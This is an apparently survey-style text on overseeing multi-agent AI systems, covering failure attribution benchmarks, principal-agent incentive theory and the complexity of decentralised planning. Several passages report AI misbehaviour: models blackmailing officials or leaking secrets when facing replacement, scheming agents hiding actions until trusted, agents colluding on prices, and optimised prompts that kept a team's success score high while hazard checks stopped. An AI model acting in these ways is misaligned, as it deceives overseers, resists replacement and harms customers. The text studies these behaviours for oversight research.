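The agents' inputs matter most for attributing a failure. Without them, knowing how the system was designed does little to help the diagnosing agent. An overseer who sees only outputs can tell that an agent wrote something false, but often can't tell whether the agent invented it or copied it from a bad source. The inputs are therefore especially useful for finding the exact step that failed.

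Late errors are also easier to find than early ones. In Magentic-One, the diagnosing agent found the step where the error occurred for 52 per cent of failures that began in the last third of the run, but only 8 per cent of those that began in the first third. An early mistake, such as a poor division of the task, can look reasonable until work much later in the run fails because of it.

### Is there a true culprit?

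These accuracy figures depend on the labels being right. Before discussing their answers, the TraceElephant annotators had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. This statistic is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In a long trace, two people rarely pick the same step by chance. An alpha of 0.64 therefore suggests that two annotators chose the same step about two-thirds of the time. They had complete traces, so missing information about the agents' inputs doesn't explain the rest.

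The three experts who labelled Who&When each spent between 23 and 31 hours on the work, yet were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. Several agents had often made mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which mistake was the most serious can be subjective. The annotators settled uncertain cases by discussion, but their consensus doesn't show that there was only one right answer. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) notes that agreement among annotators is often low in this kind of work.

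Some of this ambiguity comes from the definition. As *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, correcting any one of several steps may be enough to prevent the failure. Who&When's rule selects the earliest of these steps. TraceElephant's rule selects the step at which failure becomes inevitable, taking into account which agent was supposed to catch errors. If a researcher agent invents a fact at step 3 and a checking agent misses it at step 5, the Who&When rule attributes the failure to the researcher, while the TraceElephant rule attributes it to the checker. Both answers can be useful, since the overseer may want to improve both agents.

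Sometimes no single correction is enough. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, describe a Who&When run in which a browsing agent returned incomplete definitions for a programming language, the orchestrator passed them on without checking, and an assistant made up an answer. By their analysis, correcting either of the first two errors would have helped but not fully resolved the failure. In such cases they attribute the failure to the step whose correction helps most, which here was the assistant's made-up answer.

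Replaying a run can show whether a labelled step was decisive, and often it wasn't. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that only 11.1 per cent of failures on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, have a decisive step that replay can verify. Across benchmarks, the share ranges from 0 to 87.4 per cent. When few failures have such a step, the label usually marks the point where the agent gave up, so a program that always names the last step will look very accurate without analysing the run.

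### The best results of late 2026

Methods have improved considerably since Who&When appeared. Wang and colleagues' method has a language model list possible errors and draw a graph of which steps depend on which. It then searches the steps around the most likely error, estimating how much correcting each one would improve the outcome. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead runs the trace through a language model and records the model's internal activations at each step. A small network trained on earlier successes and failures then uses these activations to rank the steps by how likely they are to be the decisive error.

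The table shows how often each method finds the labelled step. The first three rows come from Jin and colleagues' tests. For each column, the last row gives Wang and colleagues' best result among six language models.

| Method | Who&When, automatically built teams | Who&When, hand-built team | TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | TraceElephant, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random step | 16% | 6% | 13% | 6% |
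| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32% | 19% | 29% | 16% |
| ReCast | 45% | 33% | 36% | 27% |
| DCFA | 53% | 24% | not reported | not reported |

The automatically built teams have the shortest logs, averaging about nine steps, compared with about 52 for the hand-built team. Finding one step in nine is much easier than finding one in 52, so the 33 per cent on the hand-built team is arguably more impressive. Progress on TraceElephant is less clear, because Chen and colleagues had already reached 33 per cent on both of these systems by re-running them, although their diagnosing agent knew the correct answer to the task.

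ReCast also reaches 91 per cent on a newer collection, Who&When Pro, and 84 per cent on another, AFTraj-2K, but for each test Jin and colleagues trained it on other failures from the same collection. An overseer with thousands of labelled failures from one system might hope for similar results, but the scores in the table are a better guide to how the method would perform on a team it hasn't seen before.

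Newer general-purpose models do better too, without special training. On *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 identified the decisive step in 45 per cent of failed runs, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45 and 50 per cent in repeated tests.

### Testing a diagnosis by repairing the run

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses no labels. It simulates the back office of an online shop, where a worker agent issues refunds, cancels orders and corrects stock records. After the worker fails, a diagnosing model reads the complete record and proposes a replacement for the action at one step. The experimenters restore the simulation to that step, carry out an action and let the worker continue, five times with the replacement and five times with the original action as a placebo. The diagnosis gets credit only for the difference in success rates between the two sets of runs.

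The placebo, restarting a failed run without changing anything, matters because agents often recover by themselves. When Canale and Soulis did this at random steps, 28 per cent of the runs succeeded.

One study tested how well 13 recent models could diagnose and correct 62 failures. Grok 4.7 raised the success rate the most, by 51 percentage points, but the differences between models were too small to rank them. For five of the failures, no model's correction ever led to success. Using the most successful correction from any model for each failure would have led to success 72 per cent of the time. These figures understate the models' ability to diagnose failures, because a worker can make a new mistake after receiving a good correction.

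Two different answers can both be right, as in one case where the worker sent a customer an email that left out required information. Nine models corrected that step by writing a better email. Seven of their corrections succeeded all five times and the other two succeeded four times out of five, compared with once for the placebo. Two other models corrected a step nine steps earlier by having the worker look up an order. Their corrections succeeded three times out of five, compared with none for the placebo at that step. A benchmark with one labelled step would have marked one of these groups wrong.

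Across all the failures, pairs of models chose the same step 62 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the most common choice more often than any other model, but ranked eighth at repairing failures. So a model that makes the expected choice doesn't necessarily give the most helpful advice.

Explaining a failure afterwards is also different from preventing it. When GPT-6.1 Sol had to intervene during a run, without knowing whether the run would fail, the improvement fell from 45 to 31 points on the same failures. It tended to step in early and have the worker read something, but the worker could still make its original mistake afterwards. For the three other models that did both tasks, the difference was too small to be conclusive.

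All these runs had a single worker in a simulation that the experimenters could restore exactly. A team would be harder, because a correction might have to change what several agents know. A repair may also work only in the run it was made for, such as sending one crew to site 1 in the two-alarm problem.

### How much a complete record would help

The TraceElephant results suggest that missing information accounts for roughly a third of the difficulty. The diagnosing model identifies the responsible step 17 per cent of the time from outputs alone, and 33 per cent when it has complete traces and can repeat the run. The annotators' agreement suggests that ambiguous labels limit any method to about two-thirds accuracy. If so, there are about 50 points to gain over outputs alone, and better information supplies 16 of them.

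This estimate depends on the models used, which dated from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models would probably infer more from the same record. The estimate may also understate how much information is missing in ordinary use, because even the output-only traces contain every agent's output, whereas a user of a coding product may see only one consolidated answer.

For many purposes, an overseer doesn't have to identify the agent at fault in every run. Zhang and colleagues' three methods were unreliable on individual failures, but all of them correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one in the hand-built team that made decisive errors most often. In TraceElephant, too, agents that deal with websites, files or other outside systems account for around half of the failures. That may be because their work is harder, so before replacing such an agent, the overseer should check whether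 another one would do better with the same inputs.

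## When the agents do not share the overseer's goal

Most of the results so far assume that all the agents want the same thing. An overseer who finds a team-optimal joint policy can simply announce it, because no agent would gain by departing from it. Without a common objective, an agent may prefer a different policy, and it may lie about what it has seen. The overseer needs rules that make the agents want to do what the overseer wants.

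Economists call this a *principal-agent problem*, in which the *principal*, here the overseer, delegates work to agents. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) distinguishes two things the principal may not know about an agent. *Hidden information*, also called *adverse selection*, is something the agent knows about itself before it gets the job, such as a weakness it conceals. *Hidden action*, also called *moral hazard*, is something the agent does afterwards, such as reading three files and reporting that it checked forty.

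### Why sharing the output leads to too little effort

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied hidden action by several agents who produce something together. Suppose two agents work on one product. Each hour that either of them works adds 10 dollars to its value. Working a hours costs an agent a²/2 dollars, so each hour is harder than the one before. The value of the product minus the cost of the effort is

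10(a₁ + a₂) − a₁²/2 − a₂²/2

This is highest when both work ten hours. The product is then worth 200 dollars, each agent's effort costs 50, and 100 dollars remain.

Now suppose the principal sees only the value of the finished product, and the agents split it equally. Agent 1 ends up with 5(a₁ + a₂) − a₁²/2, which is highest at five hours whatever agent 2 does. It bears the full cost of an extra hour but gets only half of the 10 dollars it adds. If both work five hours, each ends up with 50 − 12.50 = 37.50 dollars, but each would get 50 if both worked ten. An agent that works ten hours while the other works five ends up with only 25.

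Unequal shares don't solve the problem. An agent with a share *s* of the value works 10 × *s* hours, so both would work 10 hours only if each received all of the value. Holmstrom proved that no other rule works either, even with bonuses and fines, if the agents' payments must always add up to the value of the product. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) fills in the details of the proof. When both agents are working the right amount, an agent that slacks off enough to reduce the value by 1 dollar saves about 1 dollar of effort. To deter this, its pay has to fall by at least 1 dollar. But the principal can't tell who slacked off, so both agents' pay has to fall by that much, which is at least 2 dollars in total. Payments that add up to the value can fall by only 1 dollar in total, because that is how much the value fell.

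### Breaking the budget or measuring more

The principal can solve the problem by sometimes keeping part of the value. For example, it could pay each agent 60 dollars if the product is worth at least 200 and nothing otherwise. If one agent works ten hours, the other comes out 60 − 50 = 10 dollars ahead by doing the same, and can't make a profit by doing less. Holmstrom suggests that this gives firms with outside owners an advantage over partnerships, which divide everything among the people who do the work.

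Under the bonus, both agents may do nothing, because if one doesn't work, the other would need 20 hours, at a cost of 200 dollars, to earn its 60. The principal also gains from a near miss, since it keeps 199 dollars if the product is worth 199 but only 80 if it is worth 200. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, adds that such contracts don't generally achieve the best effort levels when agents dislike risk.

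If the principal can see how long each agent works, it can pay 10 dollars an hour. Both agents then work ten hours, and their pay adds up to exactly 200. Measuring the output in more detail can also be enough. *Joint Production in Teams* considers output with several measurable dimensions, which might be speed, accuracy and cost. If each of n agents chooses a single level of effort and the output has more than n/(n − 1) dimensions, a rule that pays out the full value can almost always bring out the right effort. Two agents therefore need three dimensions, and larger teams need two.

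*Monitoring Teams* (Halac, Kremer and Winter, 2024) finds that a principal that can measure only the joint performance of groups should make the groups equal in size and put dissimilar agents in each. To rule out the outcome in which nobody works, the principal should also use all of its monitoring capacity.

### Changing the size of the team

Larger teams are often harder to measure. In Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, the principal chooses both the number of agents n and a bonus rate b, but sees only a noisy measure of their total effort:

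y = e₁ + … + eₙ + ε

The noise ε has variance G(n)σ², where G(n) grows faster than n. Each agent receives a fixed payment plus b for each unit of y. A higher rate brings out more effort but makes the agents' pay more variable, and the principal has to compensate them for that risk. If a unit of effort is worth q, the best rate for a team of a given size is

b = q / (1 + rcG(n)σ²)

where r measures how much the agents dislike risk and c how costly they find effort.

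Suppose G(n) = n² and rcσ² = 0.01. The best team has ten agents, and the best incentive rate is q/2. If σ² then quadruples, a principal that keeps all ten agents should cut the rate to q/5. It does better to cut the team to five, the new optimal size, and keep the rate at q/2.

This result holds exactly only if G(n) is a constant times a power of n, though Ray calls it general. Otherwise the best rate still falls as measurement gets noisier, but by less than it would in a team of fixed size. The result also assumes identical agents. When Ray adds a supervising agent that must be paid to monitor carefully, the workers' rate stays constant under the same condition, but more noise lowers the supervisor's rate because the principal shrinks the team and a smaller team needs less supervision.

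### Whether AI agents have effort and payment

Ray suggests that an AI agent may dislike risk because a low payoff could use up its computing budget and shut it down. This is a rather strained analogy to a worker's fear of losing income. The idea of effort is easier to apply to AI agents, since an agent can spend more or fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and can run or skip a check.

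When the agent belongs to another firm, the overseer pays it actual money. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026), the customer pays a share α of the answer's value without seeing which model the agent used or how many tokens it spent. Quality rises with the number of tokens but levels off at a maximum M. Let τ be the smallest share at which any work is worthwhile for the agent. With a single model available, quality is M(1 − τ/α), and the customer's best offer is α = √τ. If τ = 0.04, the customer offers 20 per cent and gets 80 per cent of the maximum quality, whereas an agent that received the full value would deliver 96 per cent. When several models are available, a larger share can also lead the agent to use a better one. Sreenivas and Larson point out that the usual practice of paying per token rewards long answers and the secret use of cheaper models.

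When one company runs all the agents, the closest thing to payment is a reward in training or a score described in the prompt. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested whether models respond to such scores. An agent could either earn 0.35 points by answering its own question or give up k points to look up a hazard that another agent faced. In the version with scripted partners, the lookup guaranteed the team's success, which was worth 1 point, and the agent received a share α of that point. The agent therefore scored higher by looking up the hazard only if α was greater than 0.35 + k, but the team as a whole benefited from the lookup at every value of k tested.

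GPT-5.6 Sol followed its own payoff closely, never looking up the hazard when α was 0.05 below the break-even point and always doing so when α was 0.05 above it. But Fable 5 looked up the hazard in 97.9 per cent of the cases where doing so lowered its own score, and Opus 4.8 did in 46.3 per cent. Both models correctly identified the higher-scoring choice, and they sometimes explained that they were accepting the loss to protect the other agent. When its partner was also free to choose, Fable 5 looked up the hazard less often, 56 per cent of the time with no fee and 6 per cent at a fee of 0.15, and the team never succeeded. A stated score can therefore act as an incentive, but how well it does depends on the model and the situation.

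Unlike money, rewards in training don't have to come out of a budget. A developer could credit each of the two agents above with the full 10 dollars that an hour of work adds, and both would then learn to work ten hours. So Holmstrom's result doesn't prevent a developer from training a team to put in enough effort.

Rewarding the joint result has a different weakness. Agents may find a way to achieve it without the effort the overseer wanted. When Malenfant used an automatic method to improve the prompts of the model Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22 to 100 per cent, while lookups fell from 51 per cent to almost zero. The new prompts worked because the option with the highest visible value was always the hazardous one. When Malenfant removed this pattern, success fell to 12.5 per cent, and reversing the pattern reduced it to zero. An overseer who measured only success would have approved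 a team that had almost stopped checking for hazards.

### The case for treating agents as self-interested

Rauba and colleagues think that the principal-agent view applies to multi-agent systems in general, including those in which the principal is itself a language model. Their argument has five steps:

1. Agents receive information specific to their tasks, which the principal and the other agents don't automatically get.
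2. Keeping the principal fully informed would be costly, because it would have to process every tool call, document and reasoning trace.
3. There is therefore relevant information about what the agents knew and did that the principal doesn't see.
4. Agents may have goals that differ from the principal's.
5. An agent with a different goal, private information and an awareness of how the principal oversees it may do best by hiding what it is doing.

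The first three steps describe ordinary delegation, as when a subagent reads forty log files and returns two lines. Rauba and colleagues argue that there would be little reason to delegate if watching took no effort, which is their reply to the possible objection that better technology will let the principal see everything.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. Much of the evidence for it comes from simulations in which models faced replacement or a conflict between goals. Some of the models blackmailed officials or leaked secrets. These tests show that models can act against their principals, but they don't measure how often subagents do so in ordinary work.

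Rauba and colleagues call the behaviour in the last step *scheming* and use the economic distinction to separate two kinds. An agent that is already working against its principal relies on hidden action, so closer monitoring may expose it. An agent that behaves well until it has gained the principal's trust relies on hidden information. Monitoring it before then reveals nothing wrong, so the principal needs tests to tell it apart from a loyal agent.

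The principal can limit what the agents can do or change what they gain from doing it. Limits such as narrow permissions work whatever an agent wants, but incentives work only if the principal can offer or withhold something the agent wants. Rauba and colleagues concede that it isn't clear what a contract with a language model would be.

### Obedient agents that work badly together

Even agents that do exactly what their own principals want can produce a bad result. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies cases where several principals each have their own agent. *Control* means each agent acts as its principal wants, and *cooperation* means the agents work well together. Either can fail because the parties want different things (a problem of *alignment*) or because the agents aren't competent enough (a problem of *capabilities*).

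In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a beachfront road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion costs each car 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. The table gives the value to car 1 and then to car 2:

| | Car 2 takes the motorway | Car 2 takes the beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 takes the motorway | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| Car 1 takes the beachfront | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

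Suppose each passenger wants exactly what their car wants. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and the passengers get 6 in total, when they would have got 8 if one car had taken the beachfront. Cooperation has failed even though control is perfect. Sourbut and colleagues prove that such a failure can deprive the principals of almost everything they could have gained, even in a game with two agents, two actions each and only one equilibrium.

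They also define four measures, covering alignment and capabilities for both control and cooperation. Even when three of these measures are fixed, the fourth can take any value, depending on the game. Evidence that each agent obeys its user therefore doesn't guarantee that a group of such agents will do well. Anthropic's three agents with conflicting translation instructions were all trying to follow them when they began sabotaging one another.

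To estimate these measures, an overseer has to observe the agents both alone and together. Sourbut and colleagues find that alignment is much easier to infer from such observations than capabilities are.

### Agents that cooperate too well

Sometimes the overseer would rather the agents didn't cooperate. In the simulated market where Anthropic's agents matched prices through a public listings board, all of them bought goods at a wholesale price of 10, and each tried to maximize its own profit. A seller can win customers by slightly undercutting the others, so competition should push prices down towards 10. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One warned in the first round that a price war would hurt everyone's margins, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

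Anthropic also counts the price matching that continued without a direct channel as collusion. Matching alone doesn't prove collusion, because competition between sellers with equal costs also leads to equal prices. Prices that stay well above 10 would be stronger evidence.

If the sellers are the principals, this is a success for both control and cooperation, at the customers' expense. It is also a warning to an overseer who hopes to keep agents honest by making them compete. Holmstrom showed that competition between agents is valuable only for the information it reveals. For instance, if two agents face the same difficulties and only one does badly, the difficulties probably didn't cause the bad result. If the agents coordinate their results, the overseer learns much less from comparing them.

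### Planning against an opponent

Opposed interests also make planning harder in the worst case. A *partially observable stochastic game* is like a Dec-POMDP, except that the agents can have different rewards. In *Competition adds complexity*, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2007) ask whether the agents on one side have policies that give each of them a positive expected reward whatever the other side does. An overseer might ask this about two trusted agents that share a workspace with two agents controlled by an attacker.

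With two or more agents on each side, this problem is complete for NEXP^NP, the class of problems that would be in NEXP if a computer could also get instant answers to NP questions, including exponentially long ones. The extra difficulty comes from checking a proposed solution. For a cooperative team, we only have to calculate the joint policy's reward. Here, we have to check the trusted agents' policies against every possible response by their opponents.

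The proof extends the tiling quiz. The trusted agents must tile their board so that its last row can't be the first row of any valid tiling by their opponents. Nobody has proved that NEXP^NP is larger than NEXP, and such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

### Choosing the agents' goals

Developers train their agents, so they could try to give every agent the overseer's objective, whereas employers can't choose what their employees want. If that worked, the theory of teams would apply again. Fable 5's willingness to give up points for another agent offers some support for this idea, since it suggests that a model can act for the group even when it knows that doing so won't benefit it. Developers can also test copies of an agent as often as they like before using it, which employers can't do with people.

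However, the training process that developers choose may produce goals they didn't intend. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield) compares this problem to writing contracts, which can't specify what to do in every situation. The overseer may also have had no say in the training, as when a company uses agents from three suppliers. Even after training, a malicious instruction in a document can redirect an agent. When agents serve different users, giving each agent its user's goal can itself create the conflict, as it did for the two cars.

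The reply is therefore strongest when one developer's agents work on one user's task, as when Codex delegates to its subagents. It is reasonable to assume at first that these agents share an objective, but the overseer still has to judge from their behaviour whether training produced it. When the agents belong to different firms, the overseer is often literally paying for effort it cannot see, and it can use the economists' remedies directly, for instance by paying for measured quality instead of tokens.

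## Information structures that make the problem tractable

Planning for a team of agents is NEXP-hard for Dec-POMDPs in general, even when the agents share the overseer's objective. Some kinds of team can be much easier to plan for. In most of these, either one agent's private observations don't matter to the others, or the others learn about them soon enough.

### Agents with nothing to signal

In a partially nested structure, any agent affected by another's action knows what the other knew. Ho and Chu proved in 1972 that linear policies are optimal for such a team if the system is linear, the randomness is Gaussian and the cost is quadratic. Witsenhausen's problem meets all these conditions except partial nesting.

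We can see why nesting helps by letting Witsenhausen's agent 2 see X₀ as well as Y = X₀ + U₁ + N. Agent 2 knows agent 1's policy, so it can work out U₁ from X₀ and subtract it from Y. This leaves X₀ + N, whose distribution doesn't depend on agent 1's actions. The team is then effectively static and its cost is still convex, so Radner's theorem applies. Agent 1 gains nothing by signalling, because agent 2 already knows everything agent 1 knows.

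This result is of limited use for agents that make discrete choices, as language models mostly do. Two agents that each act once without affecting each other have a partially nested information structure, yet Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that finding their best joint policy is NP-hard. Nesting removes the difficulty caused by signalling, but the agents' choices still have to be coordinated.

### When the search for a linear policy is convex

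Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) point out in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* that even finding the best linear policy may not be a convex problem. A search can then get stuck at a local minimum, as it can in Witsenhausen's problem, where the objective has two such minima over linear policies.

For example, suppose two agents each see one measurement. Without any actions, the measurements would be w₁ and w₂. Agent 1 sees w₁ and takes action u₁ = k₁w₁. This action adds to agent 2's measurement, so agent 2 sees w₂ + u₁ and takes action

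u₂ = k₂(w₂ + u₁) = k₂w₂ + k₁k₂w₁

The cost is convex in k₁, k₂ and k₁k₂, the three numbers that relate the actions to the original disturbances. The third number has to be the product of the other two, so the agents can achieve (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1) but not their midpoint, (0, 0, 1). The set of achievable points is therefore not convex. If agent 2 also sees w₁, it can respond to w₁ directly, so the third number can take any value and the search becomes convex.

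Rotkowitz and Lall gave the general condition, *quadratic invariance*, in 2006. Let the matrix K describe how each agent responds to each measurement, with a zero wherever an agent can't see a measurement, and let G describe how the actions affect the measurements. Quadratic invariance holds when KGK satisfies the same restrictions as K, for every permitted K. In the example, KGK contains the term k₁k₂, which is agent 2's indirect response to w₁. The restrictions allow this term only if agent 2 may also respond to w₁ directly.

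When the only restrictions are on who sees which measurement, quadratic invariance amounts to partial nesting. It also covers teams with delays if information travels between the agents at least as fast as the effects of their actions. Trucks in a convoy meet this condition if each truck receives a radio message before it has to react to the truck in front braking.

### Agents that share everything

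*Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2013) describes sharing arrangements that range from complete sharing, in which every agent always knows everything any agent has seen and done, to no sharing, in which each knows only its own history. Two intermediate arrangements are delayed sharing, in which information arrives k steps late, and periodic sharing, in which the agents pool everything every k steps. If k = 3, agents acting at step 11 know one another's histories up to step 8 with delayed sharing and up to step 9 with periodic sharing. At step 12, agents with periodic sharing know everything, while those with delayed sharing are still three steps behind.

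Pynadath and Tambe showed in 2002 that free and complete communication makes a team equivalent to a single agent. Every agent has the same belief about the state, so none has to guess what another knows or will do. The problem is then PSPACE-complete if the agents together see only part of the state, and P-complete if they see all of it.

The problem can still be large. Ten agents with four actions each have about a million joint actions at every step. A plan based on everyone's observations is also vulnerable to communication failures, according to Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026). Their paper, *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, proposes a model in which agents move in and out of contact, partly because of their own actions, and share a common memory while they are in contact. For example, aircraft and boats evacuating patients might lose contact where an enemy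 is jamming signals. Complete sharing and no sharing are both special cases of this model, so its worst case is no easier than an ordinary Dec-POMDP.

### Agents that can't affect one another

Sharing is unnecessary if each agent has its own part of the world and can't influence any other part. Goldman and Zilberstein consider two rovers on Mars that have to meet as soon as possible. Each knows its own position but can't see the other, and neither's movements affect where the other goes or what it sees, so only the reward connects them. They prove that planning for such a team is NP-complete if the agents' observations together determine the whole state.

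Such an agent can ignore its history, since its past positions contain no information about the other rover. Its policy only needs an action for each position and time. With 100 positions and 20 steps, the policy has 2,000 entries, while a table covering every sequence of 20 positions could have up to 10⁴⁰. The joint policy is therefore short, which places the problem in NP, as with static teams. This also helps explain why Koops's solver could handle such long horizons in two problems of this kind.

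Some of these problems are easier still. If there is one meeting point and every action carries the same penalty, each rover can plan its own quickest route, and the problem is P-complete. With several possible meeting points, it remains P-complete as long as a rover never gains by switching to another one after setting out.

These results depend on the agents being almost completely independent. In *Complexity of Decentralized Control*, Allen and Zilberstein allow one agent's actions to depend on whether another has finished some task, as when a rover can't analyse a sample until its partner has delivered it. If the number of such dependencies grows in proportion to the number of states, the problem is NEXP-complete again, even if each agent has its own reward. If the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, the worst-case complexity drops to NP-hard. Problems in which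 agents affect each other only by changing which actions are available are also NEXP-complete.

Two coding agents that work in separate repositories, and succeed only if both parts are good, come close to meeting Goldman and Zilberstein's conditions. They have one dependency if one agent can't run its tests until the other publishes a library. A few such dependencies may be manageable, but a project in which every file depends on several others loses the tractability that the conditions provide.

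### The fictitious coordinator

Many teams share some of their information and keep the rest private. Nayyar and colleagues' *common-information method* makes use of whatever the agents do share. It imagines a coordinator who sees only the common information. The coordinator can't sensibly choose the agents' actions itself, because the best action may depend on something that only one agent has seen. Instead, it gives each agent a *prescription*, a rule that turns the agent's private information into an action. Each step then works as follows:

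1. The coordinator reads the common information c.
2. It chooses a prescription γᵢ for each agent i.
3. Each agent applies its prescription to its private information pᵢ and takes the action aᵢ = γᵢ(pᵢ).
4. The agents add some of their information to a shared memory, following a protocol fixed in advance, and the coordinator updates its beliefs.

The team loses nothing by being controlled this way. An ordinary policy chooses an action from c and pᵢ. With c fixed, it becomes a rule from pᵢ to an action, which is a prescription. Joint policies therefore correspond one-to-one with ways of choosing prescriptions. Nobody has to build the coordinator, because each agent can see c and work out which prescription the coordinator would have given it.

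Since the coordinator is a single decision-maker that remembers everything it sees, its problem is a POMDP. As Sudhakara, Kartik and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Communication and Control Strategies in a Cooperative Multiagent MDP Problem*, put it, the agents become "mere evaluators" of the rules they receive. The coordinator's belief covers both the state and what each agent privately knows:

Π(s, p₁, …, pₙ) = P(s, p₁, …, pₙ | c, past prescriptions)

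The coordinator can work backwards from the last step, choosing the best prescriptions for each belief:

Vₜ(Π) = max over (γ₁, …, γₙ) of E[ r + Vₜ₊₁(Π′) ]

where Π′ is its belief after it sees what the agents add to the shared memory.

For example, suppose two devices share a radio channel, as in a problem from Mahajan and Mannan. Each can store one packet and sees only its own store, but both know who transmitted at the previous step. For simplicity, assume that a transmission succeeds whenever only one device transmits. The coordinator can tell each device either to send a packet if it has one or to stay silent. If the coordinator assigns each device a 0.3 probability of having a packet, telling both to send gives a 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 chance of success at that step, compared with 0.3 for telling only one. If the probability is 0.8, telling both to send gives a chance of only 0.32, compared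 with 0.8 for telling only one.

Suppose the coordinator tells only device 1 to send, and nobody transmits. The coordinator can conclude that device 1 had no packet, but it learns nothing about device 2. Because the coordinator knows what each action or silence would mean, its belief accounts for signalling.

### Counting prescriptions

Nayyar and colleagues illustrate the reduction with two agents that each act once, choosing between two actions. Each agent sees a common bit and a private bit. An agent can therefore see four combinations of bits, which gives it 2⁴ = 16 policies, so there are 16 × 16 = 256 joint policies to compare. The coordinator can deal with the two values of the common bit separately. For each value, an agent has only four prescriptions: always choose 0, always choose 1, copy the private bit, or do the opposite. That makes 4 × 4 = 16 pairs to compare for each value,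 or 32 in total.

The savings grow quickly with the amount of common information. If the agents share ten bits instead of one, there are 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ joint policies, a number with 1,234 digits. The coordinator compares only 16 pairs for each of the 1,024 possible values of the shared bits, which is 16,384 comparisons.

We can apply the same method over several steps. In the earlier example with two actions and two observations, two agents that share nothing have 2³¹ policies each at horizon 5, or 2⁶² joint policies. Now suppose the agents share their actions and observations one step late, so that each agent's only private information is its latest observation. Each agent then has at most four prescriptions per step. The coordinator compares up to 16 pairs of prescriptions for each possible content of the shared memory, or about 280,000 pairs over all five steps. This reduction comes partly from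 the sharing and partly from the method, because the two totals are for different information structures.

The advantage disappears as the agents' private information grows. An agent with |A| actions and |P| possible values of its private information has |A|^|P| possible prescriptions. With two actions and ten private bits, that is 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits. Malikopoulos points out that the coordinator still has to search over functions, not just actions. If the agents share nothing, the coordinator has to choose their entire policies, as the designer in Malikopoulos's account does.

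### An overseer who reads the shared log

An overseer who reads a team's shared log is in much the same position as the coordinator, since both see the information that all the agents share but not what each agent knows privately. This comparison is an interpretation, because Nayyar and colleagues introduced the coordinator to simplify planning, and their theorem doesn't concern oversight.

The main difference is that the coordinator knows the agents' prescriptions. An overseer who didn't know whether device 1 had been told to send couldn't tell whether its silence meant it had no packet. Similarly, a reviewing agent's log entry of "no problems found" means little to an overseer who doesn't know what the agent would have counted as a problem.

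Some logs can be interpreted without this knowledge. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, use a condition under which the common information gives the same belief about the state and the agents' private information, whatever policies the agents followed. The condition holds if agents share all their observations and actions one step late. The log then shows whether device 1 had a packet, so nobody has to infer it from silence. Liu and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions, the condition also holds in any partially nested team whose members know both the actions that affect them and the information behind those actions.

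This would be useful to someone overseeing language models. The overseer would still need a model of how the environment behaves, but could interpret the log without knowing how each agent makes decisions. That generally isn't possible with a log that contains only the agents' conclusions, because the same conclusion can mean different things under different policies.

### How much sharing is enough

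The coordinator's problem can still be very hard, because the common information keeps growing. Liu and Zhang make it manageable by letting the coordinator discard old common information. For this to be safe, recent observations have to say enough about the current state. They express this as *γ-observability*. If b and b′ are two beliefs about the state, and Oᵀb and Oᵀb′ are the probabilities they imply for the agents' joint observations, the condition is

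‖Oᵀb − Oᵀb′‖₁ ≥ γ‖b − b′‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. In other words, different beliefs must lead to noticeably different predictions. In the tiger puzzle, listening identifies the right door 85 per cent of the time. Being certain that the tiger is on the left and being certain that it is on the right are beliefs that differ by 2, and the predictions they imply differ by 1.4, so listening gives γ = 0.7. The condition applies to all the agents' observations taken together, so no single agent has to see much.

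With informative observations and suitable sharing, Liu and Zhang can find an approximately person-by-person optimal joint policy in *quasi-polynomial* time, where the exponent grows slowly with the problem's size n, as in n^(log₂ n). For n = 1,000, that is about 10³⁰ steps, compared with 10⁹ for n³ and 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ. Quasi-polynomial methods are therefore a great improvement over exponential ones in theory, but may still be too slow in practice. In their bound for agents that must learn how the environment works, the exponent also grows with 1/γ⁴, so halving γ makes the exponent at least 16 times larger.

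If a team has informative observations or suitable sharing, but not both, finding even an approximately person-by-person optimal policy is PSPACE-hard in the worst case.

Finding a team-optimal joint policy is harder, because the coordinator has to choose the best combination of prescriptions at every step, which is NP-hard in general. Liu and Zhang identify three kinds of structure that make this choice easy:

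- Only one agent at a time can affect the state, and the reward is a sum of separate contributions from the agents.
- The agents' private information is nested, so that each agent knows everything the less informed agents know.
- Each agent has its own part of the world, its own observations and its own contribution to the reward.

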